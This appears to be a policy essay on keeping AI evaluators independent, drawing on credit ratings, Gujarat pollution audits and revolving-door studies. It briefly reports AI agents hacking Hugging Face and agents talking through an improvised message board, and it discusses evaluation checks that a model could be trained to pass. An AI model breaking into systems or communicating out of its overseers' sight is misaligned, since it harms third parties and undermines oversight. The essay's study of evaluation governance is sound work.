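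Returning to investor-paid ratings would not remove the conflict of interest, because investors who already own a bond do not want it downgraded. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned towards the paying client's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had sophisticated investors who might notice it. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop around for high ratings but argues that ending this would not be enough to make ratings accurate. Assessors with no incentive to inflate ratings can still get them wrong through carelessness.

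### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

S&P chose when to change its payer, so other changes at the agency could have affected its ratings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, reduced this problem by randomly assigning factories to a new system.

Since 1996, a court order in the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain heavily polluting factories to send the state regulator a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The system had safeguards that would seem reasonable in a policy for AI evaluators. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They could audit a factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

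These safeguards did not work. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed under the old system, and the rest followed new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits:

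1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The colleges were not eligible to audit these plants themselves, so they were not competing for the work.
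4. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges made the same surprise visits to plants under the old system. The first two rows below cover particles in the plants' smoke, and "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

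| | Plant hired its own auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particle readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Gap between the share of readings within the limit in auditors' reports and in repeat readings, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particle limit, but in the repeat readings 41% did. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors said. An auditor who makes up a number has good reason to put it just under the limit, whatever the plant emits, because a reading there is within the law and attracts little attention.

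The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit. Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. These firms reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This is the strongest reason to think that the market caused the false reports.

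A survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. It falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the highest 1% of readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to believe those readings were real.

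The share of plants that met the limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. Accurate reports changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

### Which part of the package worked

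The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because the researchers introduced the first three together and had too few plants to test each one separately. They also expected the parts to depend on each other. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can simply keep the extra money. If auditors are checked but plants still choose them, a reputation for leniency still brings in work. And an auditor assigned at random for a fee below the cost of the measurements has a reason to skip them.

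The pollution that auditors reported fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses helped, but they began at the same time for all the plants under the new rules, so there was no comparison group without them. Surprise checks may have helped even without the other changes. When the colleges began visiting plants under the old system, auditors who had recently had a client checked became more accurate at those plants.

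Gujarat adopted only part of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the state began randomly assigning auditors and fixing their fees in January 2015, but by 2019 officials were reading the audit reports instead of having repeat checks done at the plants. 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the omission. An official who only reads a report cannot tell whether the auditor took the measurements, so the experiment's results may not apply to this weaker version.

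Two other Indian states considered the scheme but did not adopt it. India's 2025 national audit rules do provide for random assignment, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the rules also need pooled payment, rotation of auditors and penalties for false reports.

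An AI evaluator's work is harder to check than a pollution reading, because two competent teams can get different results from the same model if one tries harder or has a better idea. Gujarat could close a plant that submitted no audit, while most AI developers can decline an evaluator they dislike. Even with the threat of closure, roughly 30% of the plants in the study submitted no report in a given year, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them.

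### Five ways to pay for an AI evaluation

In 2013 Duflo and her co-authors knew of no auditing market in which the audited party did not hire the auditor. AI evaluation is still small enough to try something else. Each of the main options leaves somebody with influence:

| Who pays | Who selects the evaluator | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic donors | The evaluator proposes a test and the developer agrees | A harsh report costs no fees | Grants end, and the developer can still refuse access |
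| Government | Its own institute does the testing | Public money, larger teams and security expertise | Political priorities can change, and little may become public |
| An industry pool | The fund | Money grows with the industry | Large contributors can press the fund or leave it |
| The developer, at a fixed price | A regulator or other third party | The developer cannot reward leniency with more work | It probably has to be compulsory, and few evaluators are qualified |
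| The developer, under disclosure rules | The developer | It can start at once and needs no new institution | The wish to be hired again remains |

Philanthropy pays for much of the independent work today. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, call this support unpredictable and too small for a growing field. A foundation that funds evaluators because it fears AI may also prefer alarming reports to reassuring ones. Many donors and multi-year grants would reduce the pressure to please a funder, but would not give evaluators access to models.

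**Government testing** has more staff. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, compared with roughly 21 to 50 staff at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. The US equivalent was much smaller than the UK institute. Governments seldom publish much about their tests, although the UK institute is more open than most. A government may also want its country's AI companies to succeed, which could make it reluctant to embarrass them.

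The plan by Koivula and Tlaie is for an **industry pool**. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For a company that spends $100 billion a year, that is

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would rotate between companies after a set period and have a protected way to report interference. These rules would prevent a company from rewarding its own evaluator directly.

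They would not stop companies from putting pressure on the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-led body, should start the fund and provide its first money. If contributions are voluntary, a large contributor that dislikes an evaluator can threaten to leave, and the fund's managers will worry about renewal as the evaluators did. A legally required levy would be safer. The fund could also publish its reasons for choosing each evaluator, so that outsiders could notice if it stopped choosing tough ones.

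**Assignment by a third party** is closest to what worked in Gujarat, but a random draw needs several qualified candidates, and evaluators specialize. SecureBio, for example, assesses biological risks, while Apollo concentrates on deception. If only two organizations can do a particular test, the developer knows it will work with each of them again soon. An evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive, as in financial auditing, and longer assignments would make sense for AI evaluators too.

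Developers would need some right to object to an assigned evaluator, since it might have ties to a competitor or poor security. Unlimited objections would in effect let developers choose their own evaluator. A reasonable compromise is to allow one objection per assignment and require the developer to give a reason, which the assigning body would publish unless it contained a secret.

**Direct payment under disclosure rules** is the easiest option to introduce and probably the weakest. Readers learn that an evaluator depends on a developer, but not how much that dependence softened the report. This option works better with a limit on each client's share of revenue and a ban on fees that depend on the result.

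Insurers or large business customers could pay instead. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers deserves particular attention, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Customers are a less obvious choice because a bank that has built its services around one model may not want to hear that the model is unsafe, much as a bondholder may not want a downgrade.

### What METR and AVERI refuse

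METR takes no money from AI companies, and no donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Its donors include several foundations and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. The UK's AI Security Institute also supports it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Developers let METR use their models for free, and it does so for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

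AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, has a similar policy. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits for model use from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab.

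How an evaluator uses free credits affects whether they make it dependent on the developer. If a developer lets METR test a model without charge, METR gains little beyond the ability to run the test, and it would be odd for an evaluator to pay the company it is assessing. But if an evaluator's staff use the developer's models for their daily coding, the credits replace money that the evaluator would otherwise have to raise.

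Suppose an evaluator spends $10 million a year in cash and also uses $3 million of free credits, valued at list price. The credits make up

3 ÷ (10 + 3) ≈ 23%

of its total resources. If they all came from one developer, that developer's share would be more than double the 10% revenue limit for US credit rating agencies. If six developers gave equal amounts, each would supply just under 4%. Credits are a weaker hold than cash because they can't pay salaries, and an evaluator that loses one developer's credits can often switch to another's model. They still create a dependence. An evaluator could shrink it by paying for everyday use and accepting free use only to test the developer's own models. It could also publish the value of the credits it gets from each company.

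An evaluator does not gain control over what it studies or publishes by refusing payment. AVERI took no payment for its part in Google's double-blind pilot, but it gave its findings to Google in a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. The pilot was meant to test a method, so this arrangement may have been reasonable.

METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face is a clearer example. MINT Research reports that METR's staff spent six days on OpenAI's premises and published their review in August 2026. METR and OpenAI had agreed that the review would not cover how the behaviour arose during training. There may not have been time to cover it, but OpenAI also controlled nearly all the evidence on that subject, and donor funding cannot get an evaluator access to a training run.

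### Contracts and laws that leave the choice with developers

If developers continue to choose their evaluators, evaluators can at least agree not to compete by offering softer terms. Eight organizations, including METR, AVERI, RAND and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, bars payment that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. According to Brundage and colleagues, it also calls for evaluators to be free to choose their methods and decide what counts as success. Dave and colleagues add that it covers recusal and access to models.

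Shared terms help because an evaluator that is alone in asking for them may lose the contract to a less demanding competitor. If every credible evaluator insists on the same minimum, a developer gains less by shopping around. But a developer can still hire someone who ignores the standard, and evaluators who follow it still want the developer to invite them back.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this hope is a problem even when pay does not depend on the findings. They want auditors to avoid relying heavily on any one client, but think the limit may have to be higher than the 10% or 15% used elsewhere. They also propose that the lead auditor own no shares in the company, and they want standard contracts and an oversight body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They call for progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, but do not recommend one because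 there is so little evidence on how the alternatives perform. According to MINT Research, Brundage was still discussing possibilities in August 2026, including pooled industry funding and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". He was most confident that a field needs an explicit policy, because otherwise its auditors will drift towards taking money from the companies they audit.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice deals mainly with access for external evaluators. Developers that sign it must have independent external evaluations, including after a model is on the market, and must give evaluators adequate access, information and time. They are exempt from the evaluations if they cannot find qualified evaluators. This exception is understandable while there are few evaluators, but it gives a reluctant developer a reason not to search thoroughly. A developer that does search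 will presumably choose among the evaluators it finds. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that signs and complies is presumed to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

Illinois goes further. Under a law signed in July 2026, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must commission independent audits of their compliance from 1 January 2028 and publish summaries. Gujarat's original system also required audits but let companies pick the auditor, and it produced mostly useless reports. AI evaluators have more of a public reputation to protect than Gujarat's pollution auditors did, so the outcome need not be as bad. Relying on reputation alone would still be risky when readers see only a summary.

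A regulator could add the missing parts without doing all the testing itself. It could keep a list of qualified evaluators for each subject, draw one for each audit, and set a fee that covers thorough testing. The developer would pay the regulator, which would pass the fee on to the evaluator. A government institute could then repeat a random fifth of the tests with more time, and publish how often it found something important that the evaluator had missed. A single miss would prove little, but an evaluator that misses far more than others over many tests is either less skilled or less willing to look, and the regulator could stop assigning it work.

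The repeat tests are still worth having if lawmakers let developers choose their evaluators. Auditors in Gujarat seem to have become more accurate after a surprise check even where the plant still hired and paid them.

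## Controlling staff moves between assessor and assessed

An evaluator that a regulator picks and pays doesn't need the developer's goodwill to win its next contract, but its staff may still want that goodwill if they hope to work for the developer later. People who change jobs also take what they know with them. Staff moves can therefore expose an evaluator to commercial pressure and leak confidential information, even when a barrier blocks all payments and file sharing.

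### Grading a future employer

Credit analysts often go to work for companies they have rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied the ratings that such analysts gave before they moved, using difference-in-differences with other agencies' ratings of the same companies as the benchmark. The analysts' ratings of their future employers rose relative to the benchmark, but their ratings of other companies did not. Market measures of the future employers' credit quality suggested that the analysts' ratings of them had also become less informative. Sincere admiration could explain part of the rise, since analysts are more likely to join companies they admire, but well-founded admiration should not make ratings less informative.

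Stock analysts who cover banks often judge potential employers, because many banks also employ stock analysts. *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts* (Horton, Serafeim and Wu, 2017) used this overlap to look for bias among analysts who had not yet moved. Its sample contained 228 analysts who, between 1999 and 2006, forecast the earnings of both banks with a research department and companies without one. The study excluded analysts at the largest brokers, who already had the best jobs, from this sample and used their forecasts as a benchmark.

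A bank looks good when its profit beats the forecasts, so an analyst who wants to please it can start the year with a high forecast and end with one that is easy to beat. The analysts did this more for potential employers than for other companies. Their first forecast of the year was more optimistic for potential employers by 9% of the benchmark analysts' average error, and their last was more pessimistic by 22.6%. If that error was ten cents a share, the differences would be small, at about one cent and two cents, but a cent can decide whether a bank beats its forecast. The evidence is weaker for the low final forecasts, which are significant only at the 10% level on this measure and appear on another measure only after adjusting for differences between companies and analysts.

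Horton and colleagues also followed 468 analysts at small and medium-sized brokers who changed jobs. Those whose final forecasts about potential employers had been pessimistic were more likely to move to a higher-status broker. Because the data identified brokers only by a code, they could not check whether analysts were hired by the banks they had pleased.

The pattern grew stronger after the 2003 settlement, which cut research off from banking revenue. Compared with 2000, banks cut research spending by more than 40%, the number of analysts by 15 to 20%, and analysts' pay by a third or more. With fewer good jobs available, analysts had more reason to please the banks that could offer one. The settlement may have caused only part of these cuts, because 2000 was the peak of the boom in technology shares and banks would have made some of them anyway.

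An AI evaluator that refuses developers' money removes one source of influence but can strengthen another, because it may have less to pay its staff, which makes a job at a developer more tempting. METR has tried to limit this pay gap. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, says that METR offers salaries of up to $503,000. Donations to an independent evaluator partly pay for salaries that make its staff less dependent on their next employer.

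### When the next job rewards good work

On one view, the prospect of a better job makes assessors work harder and judge more accurately, because employers that want skilled people have a reason to hire assessors who have shown skill.

The best-known evidence comes from *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015), which traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend such cases had generally been more aggressive at the SEC, as if to advertise their ability, though those based in Washington showed some sign of leniency. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) similarly found that investment banks were more likely to hire a rating agency's more accurate analysts.

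These findings are compatible with the evidence of bias, because the employers differ. A law firm that hires an SEC lawyer was usually not the defendant in that lawyer's cases, so it benefits greatly from the lawyer's competence but not from past leniency. A company that hires the analyst who rated it has already benefited from any generosity in the rating. A person can also be both careful and biased. In the study by Horton and colleagues, analysts' first forecasts for potential employers were more accurate by one measure than their other first forecasts, and no less accurate by another. The analysts may have studied those banks more closely because they hoped to work there.

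Both kinds of employer exist inside an AI developer. Its head of safety may want to hire the tester who found the most embarrassing flaw in its last model, while the executive in charge of the launch may not. A tester who expects the safety team to do the hiring has less reason to be gentle, but evaluators shouldn't rely on this because the tester can't be sure who will make the final decision.

### KPMG and the stolen inspection lists

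The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, inspects a selection of each large firm's audits every year. Firms are not supposed to know the selection far in advance. KPMG had done badly in these inspections, and in 2015 it hired a PCAOB inspector. The inspector brought confidential documents, including the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year. Another PCAOB employee joined KPMG a few months later and stayed in touch with a colleague who was still at the regulator and wanted a job at KPMG. That colleague leaked the inspection plans for 2016 and 2017.

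In 2016, senior KPMG staff used the list to re-review audits of banks that the inspectors were about to examine. The firm had already signed its opinions on those banks' accounts, but the rules allowed a few more weeks to complete the paperwork, so staff could fill gaps in the files before an inspector saw them. The scheme ended in early 2017 when a KPMG partner who had received advance notice of an inspection reported it. KPMG told the authorities and dismissed several people, including the head of its US audit practice.

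The SEC's June 2019 order imposed a $50 million penalty on KPMG, which admitted the facts. The order also covered separate cheating on internal training tests, in which audit staff shared answers and some tampered with the system to lower the score they needed to pass.

The person still at the PCAOB had an incentive to please KPMG and confidential information to offer. A rule already prohibited sharing files, but someone wanted a job badly enough to break it. US prosecutors alleged that a KPMG partner told the first recruit that he was most valuable to the firm then and would soon be less so. Inspection plans go out of date within a year, which is a good reason to make people wait before they move.

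### Test questions in a new employee's head

An AI developer that learns an evaluator's secret test questions can do what KPMG did with less work, because it can train its model on the questions, whereas KPMG's staff had to repair each file by hand. Very few people need to know, so there may be nobody like the KPMG partner who reported the tip. An evaluator may also use the same questions on many models, so one leak can spoil several years of results.

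An evaluator does have a remedy that the PCAOB lacked. It can make the same comparison as with FrontierMath's held-out problems, using the questions that the former employee never saw. Suppose a departing tester saw 60 of 200 equally difficult questions, and the new employer's next model gets 70% of those right but only 50% of the rest. The uncertainty in that 20-point gap is

√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 60 + 0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 140) ≈ 0.073, or about 7 points

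The gap is almost three times as large, so luck is a poor explanation. A gap of 5 points would mean nothing. The evaluator can run this check only if it knows which questions each person saw. METR already ties each researcher's access to particular models, so its records should show what a departing researcher could have seen.

Before tightening its rules for departing staff, an evaluator should check how secret its questions are, because a developer doesn't need to hire anyone to obtain material that is already public. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* examined the tasks METR uses to measure how long a task AI agents can complete. Of 35 groups of tasks that the article could identify, 11 had solutions on the public internet, and in another 10 the tasks were public.

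Evaluation methods are harder to replace than test questions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) advised Anthropic to set aside some techniques for checking a model's behaviour and never use them to improve the model. Otherwise a good result might only show that training had taught the model to pass those checks. A former tester who joins a developer's training team knows what evaluators look for and what makes them suspicious. They could unintentionally weaken a set-aside technique by steering the model away from behaviour they remember as a problem. The developer could place such a recruit in another team for the first year, or at least keep them off training aimed at the behaviour they used to test.

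### Shares, friends and former employers

Staff also move from developers to evaluators, and they may still hold shares in their former employer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they evaluate.

Selling the shares can take a while. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR. She later sold all her OpenAI shares to limit any real or apparent conflict with METR's work, and says she would have sold sooner if she had had more opportunities. OpenAI did not let her donate the shares or give them to another employee. In September 2021 she had made a binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity. A pledge like this removes most of the personal gain, but a donor may still want the gift to be large. A rule that requires staff to sell should therefore also keep them off the company's evaluations, as Apollo Research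 does, until they have sold. It should also cover shares in competitors, whose owners might gain from a harsh report.

Former employees also bring obligations. When Barnes left OpenAI, she signed an agreement not to disparage the company. She assumed it didn't cover reasonable or factual criticism, and OpenAI later told her informally that it would release her from it. She considers confidentiality agreements and a developer's informal powers bigger obstacles to criticism, since a developer can be less keen to collaborate with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. An evaluator can't remove those pressures by requiring people to sell shares.

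Personal ties are the hardest to regulate. In its short public statement on conflicts of interest, METR says it will mitigate them where possible and disclose the rest in its reports on companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes one such disclosure: "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It adds that METR works in a research centre that also hosts some developers' staff.

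Gyges praises METR's candour but argues that the rules for accountants would probably force it to withdraw. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited company would normally count as conflicted. METR had only 35 staff in August 2026, so a rule that strict might leave it without a team. But METR could make its disclosure more useful by stating how many of a report's authors have a partner, housemate or close friend at the company, without naming anyone. Readers need to know whether the people with those ties worked on the report.

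Donors' ties to an AI company can also affect what they give an evaluator. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that in 2025 the nonprofit evaluator received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees, 6% from those of OpenAI employees, and nothing from the companies themselves. The donors attached no conditions, but people who work at a company may give less to an organization that has just embarrassed it. METR now refuses such gifts. Its earlier policy, as Barnes described it, refused them only from senior decision-makers and kept employees' donations below half of METR's funding.

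Shared beliefs can also tie an evaluator to a developer. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. Such beliefs could make an evaluator too trusting of a developer whose staff share them, or too alarmed about AI in general. Recusal doesn't help if most of the team holds the same beliefs, so an evaluator has to hire people who disagree.

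AEF-1, the evaluators' common standard, requires each evaluator to publish and apply a conflict-of-interest policy. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator whose sister works at the company he is testing and, before he has finished, offers him a job there at four times his salary.

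The charitable funder Open Philanthropy has a fuller rule for staff who recommend grants. They must list family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and anyone who supports them financially, where there may be an overlap with their work, and update the list once a year. An evaluator could copy the list but would need to update it more often, since a job offer can arrive and influence a report within a week.

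Government institutes already have stricter rules, because their staff are public officials. The US centre that tests AI models is part of NIST, a federal agency, and US criminal law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect the finances of a company they are negotiating with for a job. Ethics rules also usually bar new recruits from matters involving a former employer for a year, unless an official authorizes the work. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute come under the civil service's rules on outside appointments. These can require officials to get permission for a new job for up to two years after leaving, and the government can impose a waiting period.

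### How long should people wait?

A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between an assessor and a company it assesses. It weakens the incentive to please a future employer, because a reward that comes a year later is worth less and is less certain. It also gives secrets time to go out of date.

The case for a waiting period is strongest where assessors work inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. They make up about a sixth of METR's staff. They will learn far more than outside testers could, but will spend every day with people who could hire them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario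 Amodei, compared the arrangement to bank supervisors working alongside a bank's employees. US law makes a bank's senior examiner wait a year before working for that bank, and a similar rule would be appropriate for METR's team.

The main argument against long waits is the shortage of experts. According to 金融界, Barnes said that METR could raise the money to grow many times larger but could not find enough people. A researcher might not join an evaluator if it meant losing a year of work at the leading developers. Paying people while they wait would help, but six months of leave at METR's top salary would cost about $250,000 per person.

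Waiting periods may also be unenforceable where many evaluators work. California, where METR has its office, voids most contracts that stop people from taking a new job after they leave an employer. An agreement between an evaluator and a developer not to hire each other's staff could break competition law.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act puts the restriction on the audit firm instead. If a member of the audit team becomes a client's chief executive or one of its top finance officers, the firm generally cannot audit that client for a year. The same rule would work badly for AI evaluation, because a developer could get rid of a tough evaluator for a year by hiring its lead tester.

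Rules inside the evaluator cost less. Someone who has just left OpenAI can spend a year testing Google's and Anthropic's models, so the evaluator loses little of their time. US credit rating agencies also have to do a "look-back" review. If an analyst leaves for a company they helped to rate in the previous year, the agency must check whether the conflict affected the rating, and correct the rating if it did. An evaluator can do the same without restricting where anyone works:

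| Situation | Rule for the evaluator | Main cost | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recruit arrives from a developer | No work on that developer's models for a year | Loses the person who knows its systems best | Former employers and leaving dates |
| A tester owns shares in a developer | Sell, and no work on any developer's models until then | Delay if sales are rare | Date of sale |
| A tester starts talking to a developer about a job | Tell the compliance officer that day and stop testing its models | A test may lose a key person halfway | Date of the first contact, and who took over |
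| A tester leaves for a developer | Colleagues recheck the tester's reports on it from the past year and replace the secret questions the tester saw | Staff time | Results of the review, and a list of questions seen |
| A partner, relative or close friend works at a developer | No decisions about that developer, or disclosure if nobody else can do the work | Intrudes on private life | Yearly list, with updates when something changes |
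| A tester works inside a developer's offices | Rotation after a fixed time, and a paid wait before joining that developer | Money, and lost familiarity | Start and end dates |

The rule on job talks depends on testers reporting themselves, and a tester who hopes for an offer has a reason to stay quiet until it is firm. But the developer knows whom it is interviewing. The evaluation contract could therefore bar the developer's recruiters from approaching anyone on the team until the report is out, and require the developer to tell the evaluator's compliance officer if a team member applies for a job. Testers would have to agree to this disclosure in advance, since it would reveal that they were thinking of leaving.

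## Setting up a safety team inside an AI company

A tester who leaves an evaluation organization may join a developer's safety team and do much the same work, but for the company that wants to release the model. Developers run about two-thirds of the tests described in their system cards, so these teams do much of the checking before a release.

A safety team needs to know nearly everything the product teams know. In May 2026 a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents working on separate tasks were communicating through an improvised message board, but did not grasp what this meant. In July the company's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, compiled these dates from OpenAI's statements and press reports. An information barrier between the people who run tests and the people who assess risk would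 have made the May warning even easier to miss.

The team needs protection from people who want the launch to go ahead. They can apply pressure through the choice of the team's head, its budget, its pay, its power to delay a release, its right to publish and its access to anyone above the chief executive. Financial regulators have tried to protect assessors from similar pressure, but mostly assessors who judge other companies, whereas a lab's safety team judges its own employer's main product.

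### Appointing and removing the head

The 2003 settlement stopped analysts at investment banks from reporting to bankers, and British ring-fencing rules let a mostly independent board object to the choice of head of audit. An AI company could copy the British arrangement by letting the chief executive nominate the head of safety, and go further by requiring independent directors to approve the appointment and any removal.

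The comparison with banks is weaker at senior levels. A bank could put research under a senior manager with no direct responsibility for banking, but at an AI company almost every senior executive has some responsibility for the next model. Only the board is separate enough to oversee the safety team, and most directors work part-time.

The rule on removal should also cover closing or splitting the team, since a company can sideline a head of safety by reorganizing. OpenAI has often reorganized its safety teams. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team. That October it closed another team, which studied readiness for very capable AI.

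Closing a team does not always end its work. In May 2026, Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety committee, testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said that other teams were doing some of the research and that about 200 people at OpenAI worked on safety (Lopatto and Field, 2026).

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that at the end of July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this. A spokesperson said that the leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. In both accounts, different people are now responsible for different risks. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic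 in February to lead preparedness, but the spokesperson's statement did not mention Scandinaro. Specialists who work more closely with product engineers may hear about problems sooner, but somebody still has to assess the risks together and say whether the model is ready.

Dismissals lower down can also weaken a team. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its policies on sensitive information. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its review of the Hugging Face incident. He said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave few details.

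In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they acted within the company's norms. They say OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while Korbak was working on it. Balesni says he talked to board members about his work with other companies and checked in with his managers. Wang says she accidentally opened a sensitive email through access she had already asked IT to remove, and reported it within minutes.

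Outsiders cannot tell who is right. But even if all three dismissals were justified, remaining staff who do not know which rule their colleagues broke will be more cautious. A company can reduce this problem by writing down what safety staff may tell outside evaluators, and by having an independent director review any proposed dismissal from the team. Many companies already ask the board's audit committee to approve the removal of the head of internal audit.

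### Budget and computing time

The 2003 settlement ended bankers' control of the research budget. An AI company's board could likewise fix the safety team's budget before anyone knows the launch schedule.

Unlike a bank's research department, which mainly needs money for salaries, a safety team also needs the same chips as the product teams. The product teams need those chips most just before a launch, when the safety team also has the most to test. A bigger budget may not help the safety team, because the company may have no spare chips.

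OpenAI promised the Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. The promise was less generous than it sounded, because AI companies add computing power quickly. If OpenAI's total tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be

20% ÷ 3 ≈ 7% of the total after one year, and 20% ÷ 9 ≈ 2% after two

The team apparently did not get even its promised share of computing power. Unnamed sources told Fortune in May 2024 that it never came close and that OpenAI repeatedly refused its requests. Leike wrote when he left that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had not published a schedule, so nobody outside the company could have noticed the shortfall while the team still existed.

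A better promise would give the team a share of the company's current total number of chips each quarter. It would also name the person who can lend the team's chips to someone else, and require the company to log every request it refuses. The board could compare that log with the launch dates.

The promise should also separate research, testing and the monitoring of models in use. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. This figure is unrelated to the Superalignment promise, but it shows how a company could spend a large "safety" budget on monitoring and leave its researchers very little.

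### Pay and company shares

The settlement also took decisions on analysts' pay away from bankers. A stricter rule bars US auditors from owning shares in a company they audit. The closest equivalent for a safety team would be to pay its members entirely in cash, with managers outside the product teams setting the amount. But auditors can still get rich from their own firm's profits, whereas AI researchers often receive a large part of their pay as shares in the developer, so taking those shares away without replacing their value would be a steep pay cut.

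Safety researchers can hold large sums in company shares. Josh Achiam, who joined OpenAI to do safety research and is now its chief futurist, holds millions of dollars in its shares and has sold more than $10 million worth, as Lopatto and Field reported from the trial.

Suppose a safety researcher holds $4 million of shares and has to advise on whether to hold back a model. If a delay would cut the share price by 5%, advising it would cost her

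0.05 × $4 million = $200,000

if the company followed her advice. For a decision to stop developing more capable models altogether, the loss could be most of the $4 million.

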